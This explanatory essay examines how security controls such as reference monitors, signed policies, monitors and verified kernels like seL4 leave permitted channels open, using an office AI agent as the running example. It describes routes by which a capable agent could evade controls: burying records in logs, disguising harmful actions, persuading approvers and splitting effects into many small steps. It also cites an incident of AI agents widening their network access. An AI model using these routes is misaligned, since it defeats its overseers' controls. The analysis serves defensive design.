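# How a capable agent can defeat architectural constraints through permitted channels

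## Permissions, signed policies, logs and the channels they leave open

An architectural constraint is a limit that the system around an agent enforces, whatever the agent intends. The agent can be an employee with an account, an ordinary program, or an AI agent. In an AI agent, a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as file access and messaging. Operating systems have imposed these limits since the 1960s, when many people began to share one machine, and designers of AI agents now reuse the same mechanisms.

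Constraints of this kind determine which actions an agent can take. They don't limit the combined effect of many allowed actions, ensure that anyone reads the record of those actions, or stop the agent from persuading a person to allow more.

### One office agent and its controls

Suppose a company gives an AI agent the job of chasing overdue invoices. The agent may read the files in one folder, write entries to a log, send messages to staff, and ask a manager to approve messages to suppliers. An administrator grants these permissions in a policy, which is a file of rules. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a permission as a form of allowed access, so reading a file and changing it are separate permissions. The rules for the whole office fit in a grid called an access matrix, which has a row for each person or program that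 acts and a column for each thing they act on.

| | Invoice folder | Payroll folder | Log | Messages to staff | Messages to suppliers | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | read | none | add entries | send | send, if the manager approves | none |
| Manager | read, change | read | read | send | send | none |
| Administrator | none | none | read | send | send | change |

The agent runs inside a sandbox, a closed environment where it can reach files, networks and devices only through interfaces that the outside system provides. When the agent asks to open an invoice, the system looks up the agent's row and the folder's column in the permission table, finds "read", and opens the file without checking why the agent wants it. When the agent asks for a payroll file, the system finds no permission and refuses. The payroll cell is empty because of least privilege, the practice of giving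 a component only the permissions its task needs, and the agent doesn't need salary data to chase invoices.

When an agent sends a message to a colleague, the system checks the sender and the recipient. A stricter policy could also cap the length or block anything that looks like a bank account number, but rules of this type can't check whether the message is true or wise. When the agent writes to the audit log, the stored record of what a system and its users did, the system checks that the agent is adding a line and not altering or deleting an old one. The system also logs every request it grants or refuses, but none of these measures ensure that anyone reads the log.

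The system holds a message to a supplier until the manager answers. Saltzer and Schroeder called such a step a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before access, which lets a person judge whether the access is necessary. The system can check that the answer came from the manager's account and concerned this message, but not that the manager read the message.

### The reference monitor

The reference monitor makes all these look-ups. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the idea for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then the main defence had been to keep outsiders away from the machine. Anderson's panel assumed a malicious user who already had a legitimate account, so the defence had to sit inside the machine, at the point where a program requests data. Whenever a program refers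 to another program, data or a device, the monitor checks that reference against a list of what the user may do.

Anderson attached three requirements to the mechanism:

- It must be tamper-proof. If a user can alter the monitor, its verdicts mean nothing.
- It must run on every access. If some program skips the check, that program becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards.
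- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

These requirements are hard to meet. Anderson applied them to a commercial machine of the day, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but it suspended that check while most of the operating system ran on the program's behalf. Treating the operating system as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to analyse.

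Even a perfect monitor depends on safeguards that the concept leaves out. Anderson lists identifying users, guarding the building and the terminals, protecting communications, and keeping the hardware in working order. In the office, the monitor's protection depends on the person who presses "approve" being the manager.

The trusted computing base is all the parts that must work correctly for the security guarantee to hold. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, includes the operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor in this base and leaves out the AI model. On this view, engineers should treat the model as a possible attacker, and the guarantee should hold whichever model they use. The paper also lists people as a weak link: a user may misread a permission prompt, an administrator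 may write too generous a policy, and a developer may introduce a bug into the monitor. If the company wants a guarantee that no improper message reaches a supplier, the manager is also part of the trusted computing base by the definition above, even though no one can analyse and test a manager completely.

Saltzer and Schroeder drew eight design principles from experience with early shared systems and offered them as warnings, not absolute rules. Two of them restate Anderson's requirements: economy of mechanism (keep the design small and simple) and complete mediation (check every access). The stated purpose of least privilege is to limit the damage from an accident or error. Fail-safe defaults means that access exists only where a rule grants it, because users soon complain about a missing permission, while a missing prohibition may never be noticed. Under open design, security depends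 on keys and passwords, not on keeping the design secret. Separation of privilege requires two keys instead of one, as when a supplier message needs both the agent's request and the manager's consent. Least common mechanism tells designers to minimise what users share, because any shared component is a possible path for information between them. Psychological acceptability calls for controls that people find easy to apply correctly and routinely.

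None of the eight design principles limits what a long series of granted requests can add up to. Saltzer and Schroeder also discussed relying on records, which they called "compromise recording". Their example was a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can get in easily, but the damage reveals the theft. They thought the idea worked poorly for computers, because a break-in usually leaves no physical damage and a clever attacker can erase the logical traces. They also warned against considering protection mechanisms in isolation, because a mechanism that no one can defeat by logic may make people too confident that everything around it is safe.

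### What a signature proves

The monitor depends on the policy it reads, so the company needs to know that nobody has swapped or edited the file. A signed policy is a set of rules with a cryptographic signature that shows who issued the rules and that they have not changed since.

The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how digital signatures work. The administrator has a private key, which stays secret and is needed to sign the policy, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to verify the signature. To sign the policy, the administrator's computer first runs the file through a hash function, which condenses it into a short string called a digest. A signing algorithm then combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature. Before the monitor loads the policy, it computes the digest again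 and uses the public key to check the signature against it. The check fails if even one character of the policy has changed since it was signed.

According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a successful check gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. The company can also show the signature to a third party, so the administrator cannot easily disown the policy later. All of this depends on the private key staying secret, because anyone who has the administrator's key can sign a file that passes the check.

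Commercial tools use signature checks to control which policies can run. According to SUSE's *Secure supply chain*, operators of Kubewarden, a program that enforces policies on clusters of servers, can restrict it to policies signed by trusted parties.

A signed policy can still be unwise or incomplete. Suppose the administrator meant to let the agent message only the accounts team, but wrote "staff". The signature would still verify, and it would protect the mistake from alteration along with the rest of the file. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that authentication establishes origin, not safety or correctness. NIST also cautions that using a product that conforms to the signature standard does not guarantee the security of the overall system.

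A complete policy is harder to write for an AI agent than for older software. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. An AI agent takes its task in ordinary language, and the task can change as the work goes on. The company may want a rule such as "do not share sensitive data", but what counts as sensitive depends on context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that formal policy languages cannot express such a judgment, and it treats whether a policy captures what people intended as an open research problem. A second language model could make this judgment, but the paper objects that the monitor would then be probabilistic and open to manipulation by the same sort of input that misleads the first model.

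### Permitted channels

An agent uses a permitted channel when it affects the world or other parties in a way the policy allows, but for a purpose the policy's writers did not want. Suppose the office agent is allowed to read invoices and message staff. If it tells an employee what one supplier charges while that employee is negotiating with a rival supplier, the company has leaked confidential information even though no request was refused.

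Using a permitted channel differs from exploiting a software flaw. If a bug in the monitor lets the agent open the payroll folder, the monitor is not working as specified, and fixing the bug solves the problem. If the harm could still happen with every component working as specified, it comes through a permitted channel. The company then has no bug to fix and can only narrow the policy, which disrupts the office's routine, legitimate work through the same channel.

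Real episodes can mix the two, as when AI agents in a 2026 incident at OpenAI turned access meant for fetching software packages into general internet access. A covert channel, by contrast, passes information through something not meant to carry it, such as system load. Butler Lampson described this problem in a 1973 note on confining programs.

Security practitioners have long known permitted channels under other names. The closest is the subject of *Business logic vulnerability*, by the software security foundation OWASP. It defines these vulnerabilities as ways of using an application's legitimate processing flow that harm the organisation, whereas most security problems come from a broken or missing control. In one of its examples, no person at a company reviews transactions above $2,000. OWASP considers such vulnerabilities far less common than ordinary security flaws, but often the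 most serious in their consequences. MITRE notes in its public catalogue of software weaknesses that they are also difficult to find automatically, because they typically involve legitimate use of the application's functions.

The corresponding idea for people is the insider threat, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, defines in *Defining Insider Threats* as the threat that an insider will use authorised access, wittingly or unwittingly, to do harm. Some practitioners now count AI agents as insiders. Rex Booth, security chief of the identity-management company SailPoint, does so in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*. He adds that when the credentials are legitimate, it is very hard to tell malice from a simple mistake or a stolen account. OWASP (2025) lists the misuse of legitimate tools as one of ten risks for AI agents, separately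 from leaked credentials.

A capable agent has four ways to use permitted channels to achieve what the controls were meant to prevent. The logs can hold so many records that nobody reads the ones that matter. Harmful actions can look so much like ordinary activity that no alarm detects them. The agent can persuade the people in charge to approve a request or loosen the policy. And it can split an effect that no one would have allowed in a single step into many actions that each follow the rules.

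Unlike the other channels, persuasion changes the rules that the monitor enforces. Saltzer and Schroeder raised a related problem when they asked whether there was any way a user named O'Hara could access file X. To answer that, one has to check O'Hara's permissions, then whether O'Hara can change them, then whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on. The office agent has no permission to edit the policy, but it may write to a manager who can approve a change, so what the agent can access also depends on what the manager will agree to.

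### What the evidence can show

Unlike testing, a mathematical proof can cover every possible run of a system, including runs nobody has thought of, but only under its assumptions and only for the policy as written. Before certifying a system, Anderson therefore asked for a proof that the model is secure and a demonstration that the built system corresponds to the model.

Engineering tests examine the system as built. One successful attack shows that a defence can fail, but if a team of attackers fails to break the system, Anderson wrote, we can say only that its security state is unknown. A test with a fixed set of attacks can still compare two designs, but its score does not guarantee security against other attacks.

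Measurements of logs and alarms show how many records a real organisation produces, how many its staff examine, and how often an alarm is right. That last figure depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all events that are harmful, so a figure from one organisation may not hold in another. Experiments with people who watch screens or approve requests can show cause and effect, because the experimenter changes one condition and holds the rest steady. But the participants usually have less at stake than a manager at work and less time to get bored.

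Case reports from banks and other firms show that a route was open in a real organisation with controls in place, often in more detail than any experiment provides. They cannot show how common such cases are, because unnoticed harms go unreported. Reports of incidents with AI agents share this weakness and have another, because much of the public detail comes from the companies whose systems were involved. They are still the most direct evidence of what current AI agents do with their access.

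## What has been proved about enforcing a policy

Permissions determine which data a program may read, but not what it does with the data afterwards. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, examined this gap for a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on private data. A company might run an outside firm's tax program on its invoices. Access controls can keep the program away from every other file, but Lampson noted that it could still leak the invoices to the outside firm, or that it "may not perform as advertised".

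Lampson knew of no general technical solution to poor performance short of certifying the program, which means examining it and vouching for what it does. Poor performance at least leaves the customer with wrong outputs, which can support a claim for compensation, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign. Lampson saw more hope of technical safeguards against leaks, and his note deals only with them. He used the term "confinement problem" for the task of running a program so that it can pass information to nobody except its caller. An office agent that sends a supplier a false or tactless reminder is a case of poor performance, which the note does not address.

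### Three kinds of channel

Lampson listed the leaks he could think of and sorted them into three kinds of channel:

- A storage channel is anything the operating system stores that the service can write and an outside program can read, such as a temporary file.
- A legitimate channel carries information as part of the service's normal business. Lampson's example is the bill.
- A covert channel, such as system load, is not meant to carry information at all. Another program can detect how much the service slows the machine down.

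The bill is the closest of these to a permitted channel, because the service's owner needs a copy to get paid. A dishonest service can choose the amounts so that they encode the customer's data. Lampson estimated that a strict format for bills could cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, enough to identify one supplier out of a thousand.

The simplest rule that guarantees confinement is total isolation, which forbids the confined program to call any other program, including the operating system. Lampson rejected this as impractical. A looser rule lets the program call others if they are confined too, or if the customer trusts them not to leak. Nobody can confine the operating system, so the customer has to trust it, and its designers have to find and block every channel it offers. Lampson thought there was unlikely to be a rigorous way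 to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed masking, in which the caller, not the confined program, determines everything that goes into them. When the legitimate channel is a bill, the caller calculates the amount from the service owner's published terms, and the service may refuse the job. Companies already buy goods this way with purchase orders. When the covert channel is system load, the operating system must make the program's load match what the caller specified, for example by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk accesses.

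Masking works for a bill because the customer can calculate the right amount without the service. It works less well for the office agent's messages. The company could write every reminder in advance and let the agent choose only the recipient, but the choice of recipient can still carry information. The company would also lose the tailored wording it wanted an agent for.

Masking a covert channel can also take a lot of resources. Lampson therefore suggested a less demanding option for customers who can accept some leakage: limiting the channel's capacity, the amount of information it can carry in a given time. The US Defense Department later put such limits into the Orange Book, its standard for evaluating secure computers. At the B2 level, designers had to remove storage channels faster than one bit per second, and the audit log had to be able to record the use of any storage channel faster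 than a tenth of a bit per second.

In *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, Proctor and Neumann (1992) argued that a slow covert channel only postpones the harm. In their example, a spy using a channel so noisy that it leaks a millionth of a bit per second could still get the answer to a yes-or-no question in about twelve days. At a tenth of a bit per second, a channel carries 8,640 bits a day, or roughly a thousand characters of text. They accepted slow channels only in special cases, such as tactical data that stops being secret before it can get out. Otherwise, they wanted designers to eliminate covert channels by giving each level of secrecy its own processor. Their argument also applies to other kinds of channels, because limiting the speed of a leak does not limit how much eventually gets out.

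### What a monitor can enforce by watching and halting

Lampson argued from examples, whereas Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) proved a general result about monitors that watch a program run and halt it when it is about to break the policy. These include reference monitors, firewalls and most protection mechanisms in operating systems. Such a monitor has information only about the steps the program has taken and the step it is about to take, not about later steps or what the program would have done with different data.

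Schneider represents a run as a finite or infinite sequence of steps, and a program as the set of all runs it can produce. A policy *P* is a predicate on sets of runs, meaning it is true or false of a whole set. A program satisfies the policy if *P* is true of its set. The definition uses sets because some policies compare one run with another.

A monitor that watches and halts can enforce *P* only if three conditions hold:

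1. There is a test *p* for single runs such that *P* is true of a set exactly when *p* is true of every run in it. The monitor only ever has one run to judge.
2. If *p* is false of a finite run, it stays false however the run continues. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a bad beginning pass in the hope that a later step will put it right.
3. If *p* is false of a run, it is already false of some finite opening part of that run. The monitor has to halt the program at some definite step.

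A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property, which means that any violation shows up at a definite point in a single run. Schneider proved that no monitor of this kind can enforce a policy that is not a safety property.

Some ordinary office rules fail these conditions. The rule that the agent must log every invoice it opens fails condition 2, because the run breaks the rule when the agent opens an invoice and complies again once the agent logs it. The rule that no employee should wait forever for a reply fails condition 3, because any wait so far could still end in a reply. If the company adds a deadline, this rule becomes a safety property, since the violation happens when the deadline passes.

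Designers can write a safety property as a security automaton, a machine that changes state as it reads the program's steps. A monitor halts the program if the automaton has no move for the next step. Schneider's first example is the policy "No Send after FileRead", which forbids sending messages after reading a file. Its two-state automaton starts in "no file read", where every step is allowed. A FileRead moves it to "file read", where every step except Send is allowed.

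Here are two short runs with the same three actions in a different order:

| Step | Run that sends first | State afterwards | Run that reads first | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send | no file read | FileRead | file read |
| 2 | FileRead | file read | add log entry | file read |
| 3 | add log entry | file read | Send | no move exists, so the monitor halts the program |

An access matrix would permit all six of these steps, because it does not record what the agent did before. The automaton needs to record only whether a file read has occurred.

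Schneider points out that the automaton captures the intended rule only if "Send" covers every way of sending a message, some of which may lie deep inside the system. In the office, the manager and the administrator can read the log. If the agent copies a line from an invoice into a log entry, the information reaches them without a Send. The automaton has enforced the policy correctly, but the policy's definition of "Send" omits the log.

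### Why information flow is harder than access

Access control is a safety property because each violation is a single forbidden operation, and the monitor can halt the program when it attempts one. Schneider wrote out a whole access matrix as an automaton, including the steps that create users and grant or revoke permissions. A cap on the number of messages is also a safety property, because the first message over the cap violates it.

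Information-flow policies restrict what people can infer from a system's behaviour, and no test that judges each run separately can capture them. Suppose the invoice folder shows whether a supplier gives a discount, and the agent sends a colleague either "ready" or "wait". If the agent picks the word without regard to the folder, all four combinations of folder and message are possible runs, and the message reveals nothing about the discount. If the agent instead writes "ready" only when there is a discount and "wait" only when there is none, two runs remain possible, and the message reveals whether there is a discount. Both of these runs were also possible in the first case, so a test that judges each run separately cannot allow the first behaviour and reject the second.

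The classic definition of a secure flow is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982. It divides a system's inputs and outputs into secret and public ones, and requires that changing only the secret inputs never changes the public outputs. Finding a violation requires comparing at least two runs. The definition is so strict that a login screen violates it if the password counts as secret, because the screen has to respond differently to right and wrong passwords.

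A monitor can still prevent unwanted flows by enforcing a stricter policy, chosen so that every program that obeys it also obeys the original one. "No Send after FileRead" is one such policy, provided that "Send" covers every way of sending, because a file's contents cannot affect messages that the agent sent before reading it. Information-flow control uses rules of this sort, labeling data and restricting where the data and anything derived from it may go. Some designs for AI agents include it.

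The stricter policy also blocks harmless runs. Under "No Send after FileRead", the invoice agent could not send any reminders after opening its first invoice, even one that any manager would approve. Schneider notes the extreme case, a policy that allows no runs, which would prevent every leak but also stop the agent from doing any work. How strict the policy should be depends on how much useful work the company is willing to give up, which the theorem does not determine.

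Schneider's analysis also covers several monitors watching the same program. The program continues only if every monitor accepts the next step, so together they enforce the conjunction of their policies, meaning that a run has to satisfy all of them. Designers can therefore split a complicated policy into simple ones and place each monitor where the relevant events occur. A conjunction of safety properties is still a safety property, though, so adding monitors of this type can rule out more runs but cannot enforce noninterference exactly.

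The result also assumes that the monitor receives every relevant step, that the program cannot alter the monitor, and that the monitor has enough control to halt the program. The first two assumptions correspond to requirements that Anderson set for the reference monitor. Even some safety properties require control that the monitor lacks. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A violation occurs at a definite moment, but the monitor cannot stop time to prevent it.

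### Monitors that edit, and events they cannot stop

Many real monitors can do more than halt a program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses monitors that can also suppress a program's actions or insert new ones, and models them as edit automata. It requires a monitor to be sound, meaning that the actions it lets through always obey the policy, and transparent, meaning that it does not change the meaning of runs that already obey the policy. A monitor with a needlessly strict policy is sound but not transparent.

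An edit automaton gains its extra power by holding back the program's actions while the program carries on as if they had taken effect. Once the sequence of actions so far satisfies the policy, the automaton releases everything it has held. Databases handle transactions in a similar way, making a group of changes visible only when the group is complete.

With this method, a monitor can enforce the rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. If the program takes two steps and then audits, the monitor releases all three actions together. If the program never audits, the monitor releases nothing. A monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce this rule, because a run without an audit so far might still include one later.

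Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce policies they call infinite renewal properties, provided that a computer can check whether a finite run obeys the policy and that doing nothing obeys it. A policy is in this class if an endless run obeys it exactly when the run so far obeys it at infinitely many points. The class includes every safety property and some policies that are not safety properties. When there are at least two resources, it excludes the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. The program could always open one before closing the other, so the monitor might never reach a point where it could release the held actions.

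Delaying works only for actions that the monitor can hold back without the program detecting it. Ligatti and colleagues give email as an example where this fails. A monitor can't hold back an email until it sees what the program does with the reply, because the reply has to come from a recipient the monitor doesn't control. Likewise, the company can hold the office agent's message to a supplier for approval, but it can't see the supplier's reaction before deciding whether to send it. Edit automata also examine one run at a time, so they still have the difficulty with noninterference.

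*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) made the limits of a monitor's control part of the theory. It divides a system's actions into controllable ones, which a monitor can prevent by halting the system, and ones the monitor can only observe, such as a clock tick.

Two of their examples show the difference. One policy forbids logging in for three time units after a failure. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or speed up the clock, but it can refuse logins until enough ticks have passed, so it can enforce the policy. The other policy requires the system to deliver on every request within three time units, unless the system stops first. If no delivery has occurred after three ticks, one could still arrive in time, so the monitor has no reason to halt the system. If none arrives before the next tick, that tick breaks the policy, and the monitor cannot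 enforce the policy because it cannot prevent the tick.

Schneider had given a condition that every enforceable policy must meet, but some policies that meet it are still unenforceable. Basin and colleagues gave a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. Roughly, every violation must occur at a step the monitor can prevent, and a computer must be able to carry out the check. They also showed that a program can decide in advance whether a policy is enforceable if a finite-state machine can describe the policy, although this problem belongs to a class that is hard in the worst case. They proved that no program can decide every case for the richer class of context-free languages, which can describe nested structures.

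The distinction matters for approvals. Basin and colleagues note that most monitors can observe administrative actions, such as assigning permissions to users, but cannot control them. In the office, the monitor can likewise observe the manager's decision to approve a message but cannot control it. The monitor can require an approval before it releases the message, but it cannot ensure that the manager approves only sensible messages, because it does not control the manager and has no test for "sensible". A monitor of the agent also cannot control what a colleague does after reading the agent's advice.

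### seL4, a kernel with machine-checked proofs

Results about classes of monitors do not show that any particular system works. The strongest evidence for a particular system comes from seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart). Klein, Andronick and colleagues gave a full account of its verification in 2014. The researchers wrote a mathematical specification of the kernel and proved that the code meets it. A proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step, confirmed the proof. The team finished it on July 29, 2009, after about 25 person-years of work.

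The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes proofs that the kernel's C code matches its specification and, for some versions, that the machine code matches the C code. Further proofs establish three security properties of the specification, and so of the code. Integrity means that a program cannot change data without authorisation, availability that it cannot interfere with other programs' access to resources, and confidentiality that it cannot learn information from other programs without explicit authorisation. Together, the proofs provide both things Anderson wanted before certification, for a kernel with about 10,000 lines of verified code.

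The confidentiality result is a form of noninterference. It is consistent with Schneider's theorem, which concerns monitors that judge one run while it happens. The seL4 researchers could compare runs because they reasoned about all the runs the kernel could produce, before anyone used it. Schneider left theorem provers out of his class of mechanisms for this reason.

While proving confidentiality, the team also found several storage channels in the kernel, some of which surprised researchers who had worked on it for years. The team removed the channels by changing the specification or adding conditions on how the system must be set up.

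The proofs rest on assumptions, which the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out. They include the following:

- The kernel's assembly code is correct. On Arm processors this is about 340 lines, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and for direct access to hardware.
- The hardware behaves as the mathematical model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code put the kernel into a correct initial state.
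- Devices that can access memory without going through the processor are absent or do not misbehave.
- For confidentiality, the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow.

The Foundation acknowledges that the assumption about channels is false. The confidentiality theorem is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model. The Foundation defends such a list by arguing that people can check a few specific assumptions far more easily than many thousands of lines of code. It also accepts that mathematics cannot prove that a physical chip has no faults.

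The kernel's history supports this account of where errors remain. According to *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use since 2009. People have found defects in versions without proofs and, within verified versions, in every category of code that the proofs leave out. This evidence comes from the project itself, but it is what one would expect if the proofs prevent defects only in the code they cover.

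Work in 2026 fits the same pattern. In July, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) described a focus on validating assumptions and improving checks in unverified code. For version 17.0.0, the developers fixed problems in unverified versions of the kernel and audited the parts of verified versions that the proofs don't cover. In *seL4 News*, the Foundation thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues. It also announced that Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the verification work, had completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, July 2026) listed unverified initialisation code and unfinished verification for multicore processors among the remaining limitations.

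### Time as a channel

Timing is the best-known gap in the confidentiality proof. Programs that share a processor also share its caches, small stores of recently used data. One program's activity changes what is in a cache, which changes how quickly another program can read memory. That speed can reveal something about the first program's data, as in Lampson's example of system load. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains that the seL4 verification does not model time, so it cannot support any claim about timing channels.

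Ge (2018), in *Time Protection*, argued that operating systems should protect time as they already protect memory, and built a version of seL4 that does so. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) describes the method. The kernel gives each group of programs its own part of the larger caches. When the processor switches between groups, the kernel resets the smaller stores that both groups use, then waits until a fixed time has passed so that programs can't learn anything from how long the switch takes. This wait is similar to Lampson's suggestion that an operating system might slow a program down to control what goes into a covert channel.

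Ge tested the design on two families of processors, but tests cannot show that no timing channel remains. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* predicted that the absence of these channels could be proved only for hardware that meets a stated contract. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) describes an effort to extend seL4's existing proofs, which rely on giving each group of programs a fixed slice of time in rotation.

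That work was still under way in September 2026. Sison reported that the original plan had caused more than 685 breakages in existing seL4 proofs, many of which relied on certain parts of the system not changing. According to the abstract of the talk, from the seL4 Summit (2026), a new approach removed the main cause of the breakages.

A link meant to carry data one way between groups can leak timing information in the other direction. Sison described tests in which copying data between separate areas of memory removed the timing channels but added roughly 19 to 34% extra time per page of memory. Total isolation would avoid the problem, but Lampson had found that programs that cannot communicate are of limited use.

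### What the policy's authors meant

In the 2022 talk *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warned against assuming that a system enforces isolation merely because it runs on a verified version of seL4. Isolation also depends on the system's design and initial set-up. If a designer gives two components permission to write to each other's memory, the integrity theorem does not isolate them.

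The confidentiality result rules out only access without authorisation. Suppose the company runs the invoice agent on a verified kernel, with the payroll folder in an isolated part of the system. Under the stated assumptions, the proof rules out any run in which the agent reads the payroll data through a channel in the formal model, however capable the agent is. But the company has authorised the agent to read invoices and message staff, so the agent could leak one supplier's prices to a negotiator without contradicting the theorem.

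People can look for gaps between a formal policy and what they meant by it. Schneider recommends deriving consequences from the formal version, running it on particular scenarios, or building a prototype and observing it. The seL4 developers test even their verified code, partly to confirm that it does what they intended rather than what the specification requires. Each of these methods depends on someone thinking of the right question or noticing a surprising answer. If an administrator's policy allows messages to all staff but the administrator meant only the accounts team, a proof that the agent never messages anyone outside the staff will not reveal the mistake.

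## Limits on many small permitted actions

A policy can set the right limit for each action and still allow a total that the people who wrote it would have forbidden. Suppose the company lets the office agent write off invoice differences of up to $50 each, so that managers don't have to investigate every small discrepancy. The monitor checks each write-off against the $50 limit. If the agent makes 400 write-offs of $50 in a month, the monitor allows all of them and the company loses $20,000.

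Lowering the limit doesn't help much, because *N* actions limited to *c* dollars each can still total *c* × *N* dollars. To cap the loss from 400 write-offs at $1,000, the company would have to set the limit at $2.50, and most ordinary differences would go back to the manager. If *N* is unlimited, the total is too, unless the limit on each action is zero.

The company needs an aggregate limit, which caps the total effect of many actions rather than the effect of each one. The monitor would keep a running total and refuse any write-off that would take it past $1,000. This cap is a safety property, so a monitor that watches and halts can enforce it. Deciding what to add up is harder. Dollars are easy to add, but information isn't, because two harmless answers can together reveal something that neither reveals alone.

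### Accurate answers to many questions

Suppose the company has 2,500 suppliers and keeps secret which ones give it a discount. It lets the agent tell colleagues how many suppliers in a group give discounts, provided the group has at least 100 members. A colleague asks about 100 suppliers, and the agent answers 38. The colleague adds one supplier to the group, asks again, and gets 39. The rule allows both questions, but together the answers reveal that the added supplier gives a discount.

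The company could deliberately add small errors to the answers. Dinur and Nissim (2003) worked out how large the errors have to be in *Revealing information while preserving privacy*. In their model, a database is a list of *n* bits, one for each record (here, 1 for a supplier with a discount and 0 for one without). A query can cover any subset of the records, and the answer is the number of 1s in that subset, with an error of at most *E*.

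Their simplest result assumes the attacker has unlimited computing power and an answer for every possible subset. The attacker searches for a list of bits that fits all the answers to within *E*. Any such list differs from the real one in at most 4*E* places. To see why, let *k* be the number of records where the real bit is 1 and the attacker's bit is 0. For the query that names exactly those records, the correct count is *k* on the real list and 0 on the attacker's list. The reported answer is within *E* of both, so *k* is at most 2*E*. The same limit applies to records where the real bit is 0 and the attacker's bit is 1, so the total is at most 4*E*. With 2,500 suppliers and errors of up to 25, the attacker would get at least 2,400 right.

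Nobody could collect that many answers, since 2,500 suppliers have 2^2500 subsets. Dinur and Nissim's more practical result, for an attacker with ordinary computing power, has a noise threshold of √*n*. If the errors are much smaller than that, the attacker can ask about somewhat more than *n* randomly chosen subsets and recover almost all of the records with linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy many constraints at once. For 2,500 suppliers, √*n* is 50. Errors of two or three would spoil the two-question comparison above, but they are far below this threshold. The theorem describes what happens as databases grow, so it doesn't give the exact amount of error needed to protect a list of 2,500.

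Dwork and Nissim conclude in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* that unless the total number of queries is much smaller than the number of records, preventing a breach takes so much noise that the database becomes almost useless. The safety of one answer therefore depends on how many other answers the same attacker can get, which a check that looks at one query at a time cannot take into account.

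### The 2010 census

The US Census Bureau tried this kind of attack on its own publications. It had published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census. It released individual records only as a 10% sample, with no location more precise than an area of at least 100,000 people. But it released tables for single census blocks, some with only one resident, because it assumed that combining people's data was enough to hide them. It had also swapped the locations of some households beforehand to protect them further.

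Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables to rebuild individual records. The easiest case is a block in South Dakota with a single resident. One table gives the resident's race, another the sex and age group, and a third the ethnicity. Combined, they give a full record that no single table contains. For larger blocks, the researchers treated each published number as an equation about the unknown residents and used a computer to find a set of people that satisfied all of them.

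They then compared the rebuilt records with the confidential census responses. Of the rebuilt records, 46.6% agreed on block, sex, race, ethnicity and exact age, and 91.9% agreed when age was sorted into 38 groups. The 91.9% figure is less impressive than it looks because the tables directly give the number of males and females in each age group in each block, which left only race and ethnicity to work out.

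In 70% of the inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fits the tables when ages are grouped. This result is stronger because it doesn't depend on match rates, and an outsider can establish it from the public tables alone. For those people, the tables amount to a copy of the swapped file from which the Bureau made them. The Bureau had approved every table, but its rules prohibited releasing that file.

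### How much of the match was chance

An earlier version of these results had a match rate of 46.48%. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) objected that the Bureau had not compared that rate with what random guessing would achieve. They simulated 10,000 blocks and drew random combinations of age and sex, and in 52.6% of cases somebody in the block matched the draw on both. Giving everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block would be right 77.8% of the time. Multiplying the two gives an expected match rate of 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's. They also pointed out that the Bureau's match rate was higher in large blocks, although reconstruction ought to work best in small ones. Chance would produce this pattern, because a large block is more likely to contain someone who fits any given description.

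Muralidhar (2022) raised a separate objection in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*. He argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, so the Bureau had no grounds for trusting the one it happened to find.

The finding about 97 million people answers Muralidhar's criticism for blocks where only one reconstruction exists, though not for exact ages. Abowd and colleagues argued against Ruggles and Van Riper that each real person should count as a match for only one rebuilt record, a condition the critics' calculation did not impose. More broadly, they argued that an average over the whole population hides the people most at risk.

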